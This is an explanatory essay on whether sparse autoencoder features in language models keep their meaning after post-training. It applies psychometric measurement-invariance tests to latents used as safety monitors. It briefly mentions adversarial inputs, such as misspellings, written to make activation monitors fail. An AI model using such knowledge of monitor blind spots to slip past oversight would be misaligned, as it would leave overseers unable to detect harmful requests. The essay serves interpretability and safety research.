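# Do interpretable features keep their meaning when training changes the text and the model?

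## What a sparse feature is and how training changes the text it reads

A large language model is a neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers that people didn't design and can't read directly. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what these numbers represent. Its most widely used tool in recent years has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that breaks the numbers into units. People then give the units short descriptions, such as "harmful requests" or "text about mathematics".

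The descriptions come from examples, usually drawn from one body of text. Developers then train the model further to answer questions as an assistant, which changes both the network and the text it processes. Users add their own inputs, some meant to mislead. A description that fitted its unit at the start may by then be wrong, and anyone who relies on it, for example to flag dangerous requests, would get no warning.

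### Activations and the sparse autoencoder

Almost all current language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. A transformer keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to that vector. The vector at one layer for one token is an activation. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still study, an activation has 768 entries. In models that write text, the activation for a token depends on that token and all the text before it. The same sentence therefore produces different activations on a web page and in an assistant's reply, even when the model is the same.

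A single entry of that vector rarely corresponds to one concept. The usual explanation is superposition: the model stores more concepts than it has entries by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. An SAE is an attempt to recover the directions. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write it as an encoder and a decoder:

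$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder takes an activation $x$ and computes one score for each latent, a single learned unit of the SAE. The function $\sigma$ then sets most of the scores to zero, and a latent "fires" if its value is still above zero. The decoder multiplies each firing latent's value by that latent's direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results to get $\hat{x}$, a reconstruction of $x$. The columns form the dictionary, and there are usually far more of them than $x$ has dimensions. For example, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4.

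Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small on average over a large body of text:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. In the second, $S$ measures how active the latents are, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the loss penalizes that activity. The loss has no term for meaning. Researchers hope that a code with few active latents will correspond to concepts, and it often seems to. But the feature, the property that people take a latent to represent, is their interpretation of the latent, and training did not fix it.

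SAEs differ mainly in the choice of $\sigma$ and of the penalty:

- ReLU sets negative scores to zero and penalizes the sum of the remaining values, which also shrinks them.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores for each token and zeroes the rest, so it needs no penalty.
- JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced for SAEs, zeroes every score below a threshold learned for each latent and penalizes the number of latents that fire.

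The choice of activation function affects whether a latent behaves the same way on new text. With ReLU or JumpReLU, whether a latent fires depends on its own score. With TopK, only the highest-scoring latents fire. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a latent with a positive score can therefore still drop out because others outrank it. On unfamiliar text, a TopK latent may stop firing even though its own score has not changed.

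### How a latent gets its label

A trained latent has an index number but no name. To label it, researchers run text through the model, collect the passages on which the latent fires most strongly, and look for what those passages have in common. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives two easy examples. A latent that fires on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" seems to be about mathematics, and one that fires on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" seems to be about typing errors.

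*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reports that modern SAEs have between a hundred thousand and ten million latents per model. Other language models therefore now do most of the labelling. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a procedure in which a model reads the passages that activate a latent, writes a description, and uses it to predict how strongly the latent will activate on further passages. The latent's interpretability score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The same paper repeats a warning from earlier work that such labels are only hypotheses.

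Interpretations of latents are hypotheses because the evidence for them is a sample. As Zhang and colleagues put it, in practice a set of examples, rather than the latent's vector, determines the interpretation. The sample can be small. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) used 15 passages per latent, drawn from 2 million tokens of general text collections. That is a normal amount for the field, but it is little evidence of how the latent would behave in, for example, a long conversation about medication.

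A label inferred this way can be too broad. Gao and colleagues recall a unit that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "all instances of 'stop'" scored high for interpretability because the scoring method gave credit for covering the cases where the unit fired and deducted little for covering cases where it did not.

The opposite error, in which a latent fails to fire on a passage where it should, is harder to see because activating examples don't include such passages. To find them, Tian and colleagues gave a language model the activating passages for a latent, asked for ten new texts of the same kind, and counted how many made the latent fire. In a million-latent dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, 1,347 of the latents they tested had interpretability scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including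 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. Human raters who did not know which texts had failed judged 79% of the failures indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83% of genuine activating passages, so poor imitation does not explain the failures.

Eighty-two in 1,347 is about 6%, and most well-scored latents passed. But the test was fairly easy, because the new texts imitated the old ones and the researchers had already excluded nearly four-fifths of the latents they sampled. The excluded latents either fired too rarely or stopped firing when the surrounding passage was shortened.

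Even an accurate label may not uniquely identify its latent. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* points out that many latents can fit the same description, so two latents with the same label may not be interchangeable. Kim and colleagues add that there is no ground truth for checking labels, and that different labelling models often give the same latent contradictory labels. One failure they list is a label that omits a context the examples share, such as topic, domain or tone. This omission matters a good deal when the text is about to change. If every example comes from an encyclopedia article, a reader can't tell from the examples whether the latent responds to dates in general or only to dates in encyclopedia articles.

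### One unit, several apparent meanings

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) shows how far this can go. BERT is a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words instead of writing text. The study predates the use of SAEs on language models, so it mostly examined the model's own neurons. The researchers ran sentences from several datasets through the same unchanged model and, for each dataset, looked at the sentences that activated a given neuron most.

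A neuron could appear to encode a single, simple concept in one dataset and a different concept in another, although the network had not changed. Each interpretation was reasonable given the examples, but the neuron encoded something far more complex than any one interpretation suggested.

They traced the illusion to the geometry of BERT's embedding space and to the narrowness of ordinary text collections, each of which covers a small part of possible English. Roughly, sentences that are close together in the embedding space tend to resemble each other. The few sentences farthest along any direction will often be close together, and so will appear to share a concept. In another collection, a different group of neighbouring sentences lies farthest along the same direction.

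Replacing neurons with latents does not solve the problem. The illusion also appeared for linear combinations of activations, and an SAE's encoder computes linear combinations before it applies $\sigma$. Sparsity should help, because a latent that fires on very few tokens is less likely to have a second meaning. Still, Gao and colleagues cite the BERT result when they warn that their own latents can look more interpretable than they are. The remedy in the 2021 paper was to check a unit on several datasets before naming it, which is still easy to do.

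### Why a latent is not a natural unit

SAEs of different sizes divide the same activations differently. One latent in a small SAE often becomes several in a larger one, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, a latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text, split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents on one layer of GPT-2 small and found that some latents in the larger SAEs, such as one for the phrase "make sure", had no counterpart in the smaller ones. Others combined concepts that a smaller SAE kept separate. A large SAE might similarly represent a blue square with one latent where a small one uses "blue" and "square", because SAEs are trained to keep few latents active. When they trained a second SAE on the first one's decoder directions, it split a latent for Albert Einstein into several,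 including ones for scientists, famous people and Germany. They concluded that no size yields the one correct set of units, and that the sensible size depends on the task. If a latent seems to vanish when someone retrains the SAE, the new SAE may only be dividing the same information differently.

Splitting leaves pieces that people can recognize, but absorption leaves a latent with a plausible label and arbitrary exceptions. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied it by having models name the first letter of a word, a task whose answers are known. In one Gemma 2 2B dictionary, latent 6510 seemed to mean "starts with S" and classified words well, with an F1 score of 0.81 (a combined measure of false alarms and misses, at best 1). Yet it did not fire on "short". Latent 1085, which fires on variants of the word "short", fired instead, and its decoder direction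 contained a small component of the "starts with S" direction. Switching off latent 1085 made the model worse at naming the letter, but had no significant effect once the researchers had removed that component. The model still represented the first letter of "short", but the dictionary encoded it in latent 1085 instead of latent 6510.

Sparsity causes absorption. Whenever "short" occurs, so does a word that starts with S, so an SAE that merges the two features can rebuild the activation with one latent instead of two. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when the second occurred only with the first, it learned a latent for "first but not second". They then tested hundreds of language-model SAEs and found absorption in all of them, with more in the wider and sparser ones.

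The exceptions to a general latent's label depend on which concepts occurred together in the SAE's training text. If new text contains more of the absorbed words, the general latent will fire on a smaller share of the cases its label covers, even if the model hasn't changed.

### What training does to the model and to its text

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of documents. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers released the data and intermediate checkpoints for every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that they used up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining, then 100 billion tokens for "midtraining" on material chosen to improve mathematics, code and question answering, then 50 or 100 billion tokens so the model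 could handle longer texts. The resulting base model has already been trained on some conversation, because the team deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning in the midtraining data.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three kinds of training, and Olmo 3 goes through them in the same order:

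- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token prediction on example conversations and teaches the question-and-answer format.
- Preference optimization uses pairs of answers, one better than the other, and shifts the model towards the better one. This stage does much to set style.
- Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model write answers itself, scores them, and makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely. For mathematics or code an automatic check can supply the score.

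Recent post-training recipes are longer. Lambert describes 2026 models whose developers train several specialist models (nine for Kimi K3) and then merge their skills into one final model. "Before and after post-training" can therefore refer to many different pairs of checkpoints.

Training a base model into an assistant changes the text it produces. Lambert prompts the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with text about an executive order, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009, much like a scraped web page. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on Llama 3.1, outputs only Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

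Three kinds of text matter for the comparison. Base model text is the kind of text found in pretraining datasets, plus the continuations a base model writes in the same style. Policy outputs are what the model being trained writes ("policy" is the RL term for that model). The SFT conversations for Tülu 3 are mostly not policy outputs, even though they have an assistant's format, because they came largely from other models, including GPT-4o. Adversarial inputs are texts that someone writes to make the model, or a monitor that reads its activations, fail, for instance by misspelling the words a filter looks for. Their authors keep the ones that work, so a random sample of ordinary text represents them poorly.

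The text and the model can each change, and studying each change requires a different comparison. In the BERT study, the network stayed the same and a neuron's apparent meaning changed with the dataset. To isolate the effect of changing the model, a researcher runs the same saved passages through the base model and the post-trained one and compares a latent's values token by token.

Ordinary post-training changes the text and the model at the same time, and researchers often change both when they train an SAE. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) first trained an SAE on activations of the GPT-4o base model over pretraining text, then fine-tuned it on activations of ChatGPT-4o over chat-formatted conversations. This is a reasonable way to get an SAE suited to a chat model. But the text, the model and the dictionary all changed between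 the two steps, so if a latent fires more often at the end, we can't tell why from the count alone.

Suppose a latent labeled "apology" fires more often after post-training. This may be because assistants apologize more than web pages do, in which case the label is still right. But post-training may instead have led the model to use the same direction whenever it is about to refuse a request. The label would then be wrong, though the activation counts could look identical. Running saved transcripts through both the base and post-trained models helps to distinguish these cases. However, transcripts the assistant wrote are the post-trained model's own output, while the base model didn't produce them and similar text may have been rare in its training data.

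## Stating what it takes for a feature to mean the same thing

Whether the "apology" latent has changed meaning depends on how it responds to apologies, not on how often they occur. Psychometricians, who study psychological and educational tests, have long made the same distinction. One group may outscore another on a vocabulary test because its members know more words. The gap reflects a fault in the test only if the questions favor that group over people who know just as many words.

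### Meredith's condition, rewritten for a latent

Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, gives a precise condition. Let $X$ be the test scores, $W$ the trait they are meant to measure, and $V$ a group attribute such as age or sex. The test is measurement invariant with respect to $V$ if

$$F(x \mid w, v) = F(x \mid w) \quad \text{for all } (x, w, v),$$

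where $F$ is the cumulative distribution function. In other words, people with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to.

The condition carries over to a latent if passages take the place of people. Write $h$ for the latent's value on a passage, $c$ for how far the concept is present in it, and $g$ for the source of the text or the version of the model. The latent keeps its meaning if

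$$F(h \mid c, g) = F(h \mid c).$$

This covers how often the latent fires at a given level of the concept, how strongly it fires, and how much its value varies. The concept can still be more common in one source than in another. Meredith assumes that the trait and the group are related, because the problem would otherwise be trivial.

Raw firing rates alone can't show whether a latent's meaning has changed. Suppose 1% of web passages contain an apology, and the latent fires on 90% of those and on 1% of the rest. It then fires on about 1.9% of web passages. If 10% of an assistant's replies contain an apology and the latent responds as before, it fires on 9.9% of replies. This is a use change, since the latent fires more often only because apologies are more common. But the latent would also fire on 9.9% of replies if apologies had stayed at 1% and it had begun to fire on about 9% of replies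 without one. That would be a meaning change, and detecting it requires comparing the latent's firing rates on web passages and replies with equal levels of apology.

Even a pure use change matters to someone who relies on the latent as an alarm. In the example, about 48% of the web passages that set it off contain an apology, compared with 91% of the replies, although the latent follows the same rule in both. Under the meaning change, the figure would be 9%. Meredith similarly points out that in hiring, the regression of job performance on test scores can differ between groups even when the test is fair. Invariance fixes how the reading depends on the concept, but inferring the concept from the reading also depends on how common the concept is.

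The condition also requires a measure of $c$ that does not come from the latent. Psychometricians match people on such a measure, and if groups still differ on an item, they say the item shows differential item functioning (DIF).

The choice of concept can decide the result. A latent that responds to dates only in encyclopedia articles fails the condition for "dates" when the text changes to chat, but may satisfy it for "dates in encyclopedic prose". Meredith argues that biased test items probably arise in a similar way, when an item also responds to a second trait that is irrelevant to the test's purpose and differs between the groups. The choice of groups matters too, because a test that is invariant between men and women may not be invariant once each sex is divided by age. Similarly, a latent could behave the same way on web pages and on chats as a whole, but differently on chats about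 medication.

People use latents to stand for properties of the text and for properties of the model's processing. A label like "refusal" could refer to either, so when the model changes and the text does not, the researcher has to decide which is meant before testing. If the concept is a property of the text, such as the presence of an apology, then a saved passage has the same $c$ under both models, and a systematic difference in the latent's value is a change in meaning. If the concept is a property of the model's processing, such as being about to refuse, then $c$ can change on identical text. For example, post-training can make a model refuse a request that its base version would have continued, and a latent that fires more on that request may be tracking the change in $c$ correctly.

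### Four levels of invariance

Psychometricians can't observe a trait directly, and whole distributions are hard to compare. They usually assume a linear model instead and compare its parameters between groups:

$$x = \tau + \Lambda \xi + \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is a person's vector of item scores and $\xi$ holds the underlying factors, such as extraversion. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, a study of a depression questionnaire, explains the other terms. A loading, an entry of $\Lambda$, is the direct effect of a factor on an item. An intercept, an entry of $\tau$, is the expected score on an item for someone who is average on the factor. The residual $\varepsilon$ is the part of the scores that the factors don't explain.

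If $\kappa_g$ is the average of the factors in group $g$ and the residuals average zero, the average score in that group is $\tau_g + \Lambda_g \kappa_g$. When $\tau$ and $\Lambda$ are the same in both groups, only a difference in the factors can make the average scores differ, as in a use change. Researchers test whether $\tau$ and $\Lambda$ are the same by fitting the model to both groups at once and requiring more and more parameters to be equal.

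| Level | What must be equal across groups | What it licenses |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items load on which factors | Saying that the groups share a structure, but not comparing their scores |
| Metric | Also the loadings $\Lambda$ | Comparing how factors correlate with each other |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts $\tau$ | Comparing group averages on a factor |
| Strict | Also the variances of the residuals | Treating individual scores from both groups alike |

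Different claims about a latent require different levels of invariance. Using average values to claim that assistants are more apologetic than web pages requires something like scalar invariance. *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes*, a study of a questionnaire about young children's teeth, gives the same requirement for comparing averages between groups of patients. Metric invariance is enough for a claim about correlations, for example that apology and refusal are more strongly correlated in one source than in the other.

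Monitoring requires strict invariance because a monitor applies one threshold to individual passages. Suppose a latent's score on harmless passages follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in web text, and the alarm threshold is 3. About 0.13% of harmless passages set off the alarm. If the mean stays at 0 in chat but the standard deviation rises to 1.5, the rate becomes 2.3%, roughly seventeen times as high. Meredith similarly objects to unequal variances in hiring tests because equally qualified applicants would have different chances of selection, and considers strict invariance essential for practical test users. Wu, Li and Zumbo treat it as a necessary condition for comparing groups. They add that the "groups" may be the same respondents at different times. That is the closer analogy for one model before and after post-training.

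### What happened when researchers gave models personality tests

Researchers have already applied these ideas to language models, though with the model as the test-taker. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 questionnaires for the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. They tested whether the models' answers depend on underlying traits in the way human answers do.

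One problem was a tendency to agree with opposite statements, such as "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted". The questionnaires include both kinds, and scorers flip the answers to one kind so that a consistent person gets similar scores on both. The researchers subtracted the average flipped score from the average unflipped one, on a five-point scale. The average difference was close to zero among about a million human respondents, 0.6 for GPT-4, and about 1.5 for the other two models, which often agreed with both statements. GPT-4's result was not statistically significant, although it exceeded that of 89% of the humans. The researchers suggest that training on human feedback may be responsible, if people prefer answers that agree with them. They did not test base models, so this is a guess.

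A second experiment tested whether the answers had the right structure. Each model answered the BFI-2, a 60-item questionnaire, under 100 short personas, such as a vegan who practices yoga, so that the answers would vary. Human answers form five blocks, one for each trait, but none of the models reproduced them. The comparative fit index (CFI) is higher when a factor model accounts well for the correlations between items, and it should be at least 0.95. For the five-factor model, it was between 0.24 and 0.58 across the three models tested and two ways of presenting the questions.

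Human answers to a similar questionnaire reached only 0.71, so a low CFI alone does not show that models differ from people. A more detailed factor model, which allows for a general tendency to agree, provides stronger evidence. It fitted human answers acceptably or nearly so, but never converged when fitted to the models' answers. The comparison therefore failed at the configural level, and the researchers could not test whether loadings or intercepts were equal.

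Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of reliability, rises when the items of a scale correlate with each other. It was 0.94 for Llama 2 when the questions were asked in one conversation, higher than the 0.87 for humans. Llama 2's answers were consistent, but they did not fit the statistical model that would justify reading them as a trait, and alpha did not reveal this. The BERT study showed that similar caution is needed with a coherent set of top examples for a latent.

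In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) examine the item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", whose loading on open-mindedness was 0.60 in a human sample and 0.25 in 100 runs of GPT-4. Squaring the loadings shows that the trait explains about 36% of the item's variance for humans and 6% for GPT-4. This is weaker evidence than the persona experiment, because the runs differed only through random sampling, and 18 of the 60 items had to be dropped because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time. A latent that never fires in a new body of text poses the same problem, because its response can't be estimated without variation.

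All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may produce different answers. The 2026 paper's more lasting point is that invariance can't be assumed between language models either, since developers fine-tune them to different degrees on different data. A base model and the assistant built from it differ in this way.

### Fitting the factor model to an SAE

The factor model resembles an SAE's decoder. Adding the reconstruction error back to the decoder's output gives

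$$x = b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{dec}} f(x) + (x - \hat{x}),$$

so the loadings correspond to the decoder directions, the intercepts to the offset $b_{\text{dec}}$, and the residuals to the reconstruction error. The encoder's biases and thresholds also belong with the intercepts, because they set how much evidence a latent needs before it fires.

The correspondence helps in choosing what to check, but in this equation the latents are the factors and the entries of the activation are the items, whereas in the condition on $F(h \mid c, g)$ the latent is the item and the concept is the factor. Equal decoder directions therefore don't establish that a latent still tracks apologies. If a researcher applies the same SAE to new text or a new model, its directions, offsets and thresholds are equal by construction, but the reconstruction error and the relation between each latent and its concept can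 still change.

Training one SAE on a mixture of sources doesn't avoid the problem. Meredith analyzed twelve cognitive tests taken by 86 women and 71 men. Three factors described the data well when the model allowed for certain differences between the sexes. When Meredith combined the groups and ignored sex, a fourth factor improved the fit, but it was "essentially uninterpretable unless one knows that it represents sex differences". An SAE trained on both web pages and chats could similarly contain latents that mainly indicate which source a passage came from.

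Four features of SAEs also break assumptions behind the usual tests.

Meredith's model has fewer factors than items, and no column of $\Lambda$ is a linear combination of the others. But the largest dictionary that Leask and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small has 128 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions. Its directions can't all be independent, so many different sets of latent values give exactly the same reconstruction. The sparsity constraint selects one of these sets, and a different SAE may select another. Two sets of loadings may therefore differ because the SAEs describe the activations differently, rather than because the model changed.

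**Non-negative, sparse values.** Factor analysis works with averages and correlations and assumes straight-line responses, but a latent is zero on most tokens and its response bends where it begins to fire. Suppose a latent stays at zero until $c$ reaches 2 and then rises one for one with $c$. A straight line fitted to a source where $c$ runs from 0 to 2 has slope 0, and one fitted where $c$ runs from 3 to 5 has slope 1. These slopes are the loadings, so the loadings differ even though the latent follows the same rule in both sources. Meredith describes the same effect for S-shaped responses, where groups drawn from different parts of the range get different loadings but may still pass the configural test. Comparing passages at the same value of $c$ avoids mistaking this difference for a change in meaning, provided the two sources overlap in their values of $c$.

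Questionnaire studies can usually treat respondents as independent, but neighboring tokens share a topic, an author and most of their context. A million tokens from a thousand documents may carry little more information about a latent than a thousand independent observations would. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the document as the unit of sampling, averaging within each document and resampling whole documents to estimate uncertainty. In a simulation, however, nominal 95% intervals covered the true value much less than 95% of the time when rare documents had a large effect on the estimates. Intervals for a latent that fires strongly in a few documents are likely to have the same problem.

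Questionnaire researchers often judge that an extra constraint has not made the fit meaningfully worse if CFI falls by no more than 0.01 and RMSEA, which measures misfit relative to the complexity of the model, rises by no more than 0.015. *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes* uses these limits while acknowledging that there is no consensus on the best indices or cut-offs. The limits come from work on questionnaires of ordinary length, so they are no guide to how much change is acceptable among tens of thousands of mostly inactive latents, where one latent that matters for safety could fail without changing an overall index.

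### Three ways for two latents to be the same

Researchers often compare two latents, for example from SAEs trained before and after a change. Suvorikova and colleagues define three measures of similarity for latents $j$ and $k$ at the same location in a model. Each decoder direction $d$ has length 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over a chosen body of text.

Decoder similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two directions:

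$$s_{\text{dec}}(j,k) = \langle d_j, d_k \rangle$$

Activation similarity measures whether the latents fire on the same inputs in the same proportions. It is 0 if they never fire together and 1 if one is always a fixed multiple of the other:

$$\rho_{\text{act}}(j,k) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{h_j}{r_j}\cdot\frac{h_k}{r_k}\right], \qquad r_i = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[h_i^2]}$$

Dividing each latent by $r$, its root-mean-square value, puts the two on one scale.

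Causal similarity compares what happens to the model's output when a researcher removes each latent's contribution. If $a(x)$ is the activation on input $x$, and $F$ now denotes the rest of the model, which turns an activation into an output, removing latent $j$ changes the output by $e_j(x) = F(a(x) - h_j(x)d_j) - F(a(x))$. The similarity is then

$$s_{\text{caus}}(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\langle e_j, e_k\rangle}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert e_j\rVert^2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert e_k\rVert^2}}$$

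Two latents can have a decoder similarity of 1 and an activation similarity of 0, or the reverse, even when the SAE reconstructs every activation exactly. Suvorikova and colleagues prove this with two examples. In the first, every activation points along one direction $g$ and has length $z$. Let latent $j$ take the value $z$ when $z$ is at most 2 and be zero otherwise, and let latent $k$ take the value $z$ when $z$ is above 2 and be zero otherwise. Both have decoder direction $g$, so their decoder similarity is 1, but they never fire together, so their activation similarity is 0. In the second, every activation is $z(g_1 + g_2)$, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are at right angles. If both latents take the value $z$ and their decoder directions are $g_1$ and $g_2$, their decoder similarity is 0 and their activation similarity is 1.

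The proof shows what exact reconstruction allows, but training is likely to produce less than that. In the one-direction example, an ordinary ReLU latent could not rise with $z$ and then switch off at 2. In the two-direction example, a single latent pointing between $g_1$ and $g_2$ could replace both, and sparsity would favor it. But feature splitting can produce a milder disagreement. In an idealized model, the pieces share their parent's decoder direction and fire on separate inputs. If a latent splits into four equally active pieces, each has a decoder similarity of 1 with the parent but an activation similarity of only 0.5.

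Causal similarity adds information about the rest of the model. If that part is linear, with matrix $J$, the formula simplifies to

$$s_{\text{caus}}(j,k) = \rho_{\text{act}}(j,k)\cdot\cos(Jd_j,\,Jd_k).$$

The effects of two latents can then be at most as similar as their firing patterns. Two latents can also point in nearly the same direction and have opposite effects. For example, let $u$ and $v$ be perpendicular unit vectors, and suppose the latents' directions are $u + 0.1v$ and $u - 0.1v$, each scaled to length 1. Their cosine similarity is 0.98, but if later layers ignore $u$ and respond to $v$, the latents push the output in opposite directions. Post-training changes those later layers, so a latent's effect could change even if its direction and firing pattern stay the same.

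The right measure depends on the purpose. For a monitor, which only reads latents, activation similarity matters most, and it has to be measured on the text the monitor will see. Someone who plans to change the model's behavior through a latent needs causal evidence. Decoder similarity uses no text, so it takes little compute but can't detect a change that comes from the text.

All three compare one latent with another, not with the concept, so none of them tests measurement invariance. Two latents could agree perfectly and share a wrong label. Activation similarity also ignores scale. If retraining doubled a latent's value on every input, the similarity would still be 1, but a fixed alarm threshold would no longer work as before.

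### A matching direction that never fires

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested how far decoder similarity can mislead when the right answer is known. Bal trained a small artificial model to compress 32 features into 8 dimensions, and the model represented 22 of them well. Bal then trained SAEs with 128 latents on the model's activations and matched each feature to the latent with the closest decoder direction. Bal counted a match as successful if the cosine similarity was at least 0.90.

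In the better SAE, all 22 features had a match, but two of the matched latents fired on none of 500 samples that contained their feature, despite cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998. Switching them off on those samples therefore had no effect. In a deliberately degraded SAE, 18 features had a match, and 3 of the matched latents never fired. The abstract gives a much higher figure, 77%, for an earlier run of the degraded SAE, but that is 17 of all 22 pairs, few of which had reached the 0.90 bar.

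The five failures came from a difference in sign. The artificial model had stored some pairs of features in opposite directions along one line, and the SAE had learned one latent for each line. The latent fired only for the feature on the positive side. Bal's matching rule ignored signs, as is common, so it matched the latent to both features. Keeping the sign would have exposed all five failures, but not another that appeared only when the same code ran on Windows. In that case, a latent with a cosine of 0.924 failed to fire because others narrowly outranked it in the TopK selection.

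When Bal forced one of the silent latents to a negative value, the output for its missing feature rose 310 times as much as other outputs moved on average. The latent's direction could therefore control a feature that its firing could not detect. Evidence that a latent works for steering is thus not evidence that it works for monitoring.

Bal also tested a published SAE for GPT-2 small on 83 concepts. The model has no true directions to compare against, so Bal estimated each one as the difference between average activations on eight prompts with the concept and eight without, and lowered the matching threshold to a cosine of 0.5. Seven concepts had a match, and one of the seven matched latents never fired when its concept was present. Seven matches are too few to estimate a failure rate. But the check that found the failure requires only a set of passages known to contain the concept and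 one pass through the encoder, so it is easy to run before a more elaborate comparison.

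## Testing one feature across two bodies of text

A few passages that contain a concept are enough to show whether a latent can fire on it. To learn whether the latent responds equally well in two sources, a researcher needs passages with and without the concept from each source. Test developers have compared groups of examinees in this way since the 1980s, and their procedure can be applied to a latent with few changes.

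### The procedure

Passages again take the place of people, and the "item" is whether the latent fires. Psychometricians compare a reference group, which sets the standard, with a focal group, which is the one they are worried about. If a latent was labeled from base text and will be used on policy outputs, base text is the reference group and policy outputs are the focal group. Both go through the same model and SAE, so only the text differs.

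1. Write down the concept and the firing rule, for example "the writer apologizes" and "the latent is above zero on at least one token".
2. Sample passages from each source without looking at the latent.
3. Have raters judge whether each passage contains the concept. They should not see the latent's values or, if possible, the source of the passage.
4. Match the passages by sorting them into strata, so that all passages in a stratum have the same rating.
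5. Compare how often the latent fires on the two sources within each stratum, and combine the results into one effect size.

The firing rule alone can create a difference if passages differ in length. Suppose a latent fires falsely on one token in 5,000. Among passages without the concept, it will fire on about 2% of those with 100 tokens and about 6% of those with 300. Assistants' replies may well be longer than the base passages, so the researcher should cut passages to equal length or match on length too.

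If the researcher collects apologies by looking for places where the latent fires, recall (the share of apologies on which the latent fires) will look close to perfect in both sources. A keyword search avoids this problem but finds only the wordings the researcher thought of.

### The odds ratio and the ETS classes

Suppose a researcher rates 1,000 passages from each source and tests two latents. They behave identically on base text and differently on policy outputs:

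| | Base text, both latents | Policy outputs, latent A | Policy outputs, latent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages with the concept | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| Latent fires on | 80 | 320 | 80 |
| Passages without the concept | 900 | 600 | 600 |
| Latent fires on | 18 | 12 | 18 |
| Firing rate | 9.8% | 33.2% | 9.8% |
| Precision | 82% | 96% | 82% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 2% | 3% |

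Latent A follows the same rule in both sources, although its firing rate more than triples. Latent B's firing rate and precision (the share of firings that are correct) stay the same, but it misses 320 of the 400 policy outputs that contain the concept. Someone who compared only firing rates would therefore worry about latent A and overlook the problem with latent B.

The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio separates the two cases. Holland and Thayer (1988), in *Differential Item Performance and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, adapted it to test items from a 1959 method by Mantel and Haenszel. In stratum $k$, let the latent fire on $a_k$ base passages and stay silent on $b_k$, and let it fire on $c_k$ policy outputs and stay silent on $d_k$. With $n_k$ passages in the stratum,

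$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\sum_k a_k d_k / n_k}{\sum_k b_k c_k / n_k}.$$

For latent A, the odds of firing are 4 to 1 in both sources when the concept is present and 1 to 49 in both when it is absent, so $\hat\alpha = 1$. For latent B,

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{80 \cdot 320/500 + 18 \cdot 582/1500}{20 \cdot 80/500 + 882 \cdot 18/1500} = \frac{58.2}{13.8} \approx 4.2.$$

At the same rating, the odds that latent B fires are about four times as high on base text as on policy outputs.

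The Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American company behind the GRE, puts the odds ratio on the scale it uses for item difficulty. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, give the conversion as $D = -2.35 \ln \hat\alpha$, along with the three classes that test developers use:

- Class A, negligible: $|D|$ is below 1 or does not differ significantly from 0.
- Class B, intermediate: everything between A and C.
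- Class C, large: $|D|$ is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1.

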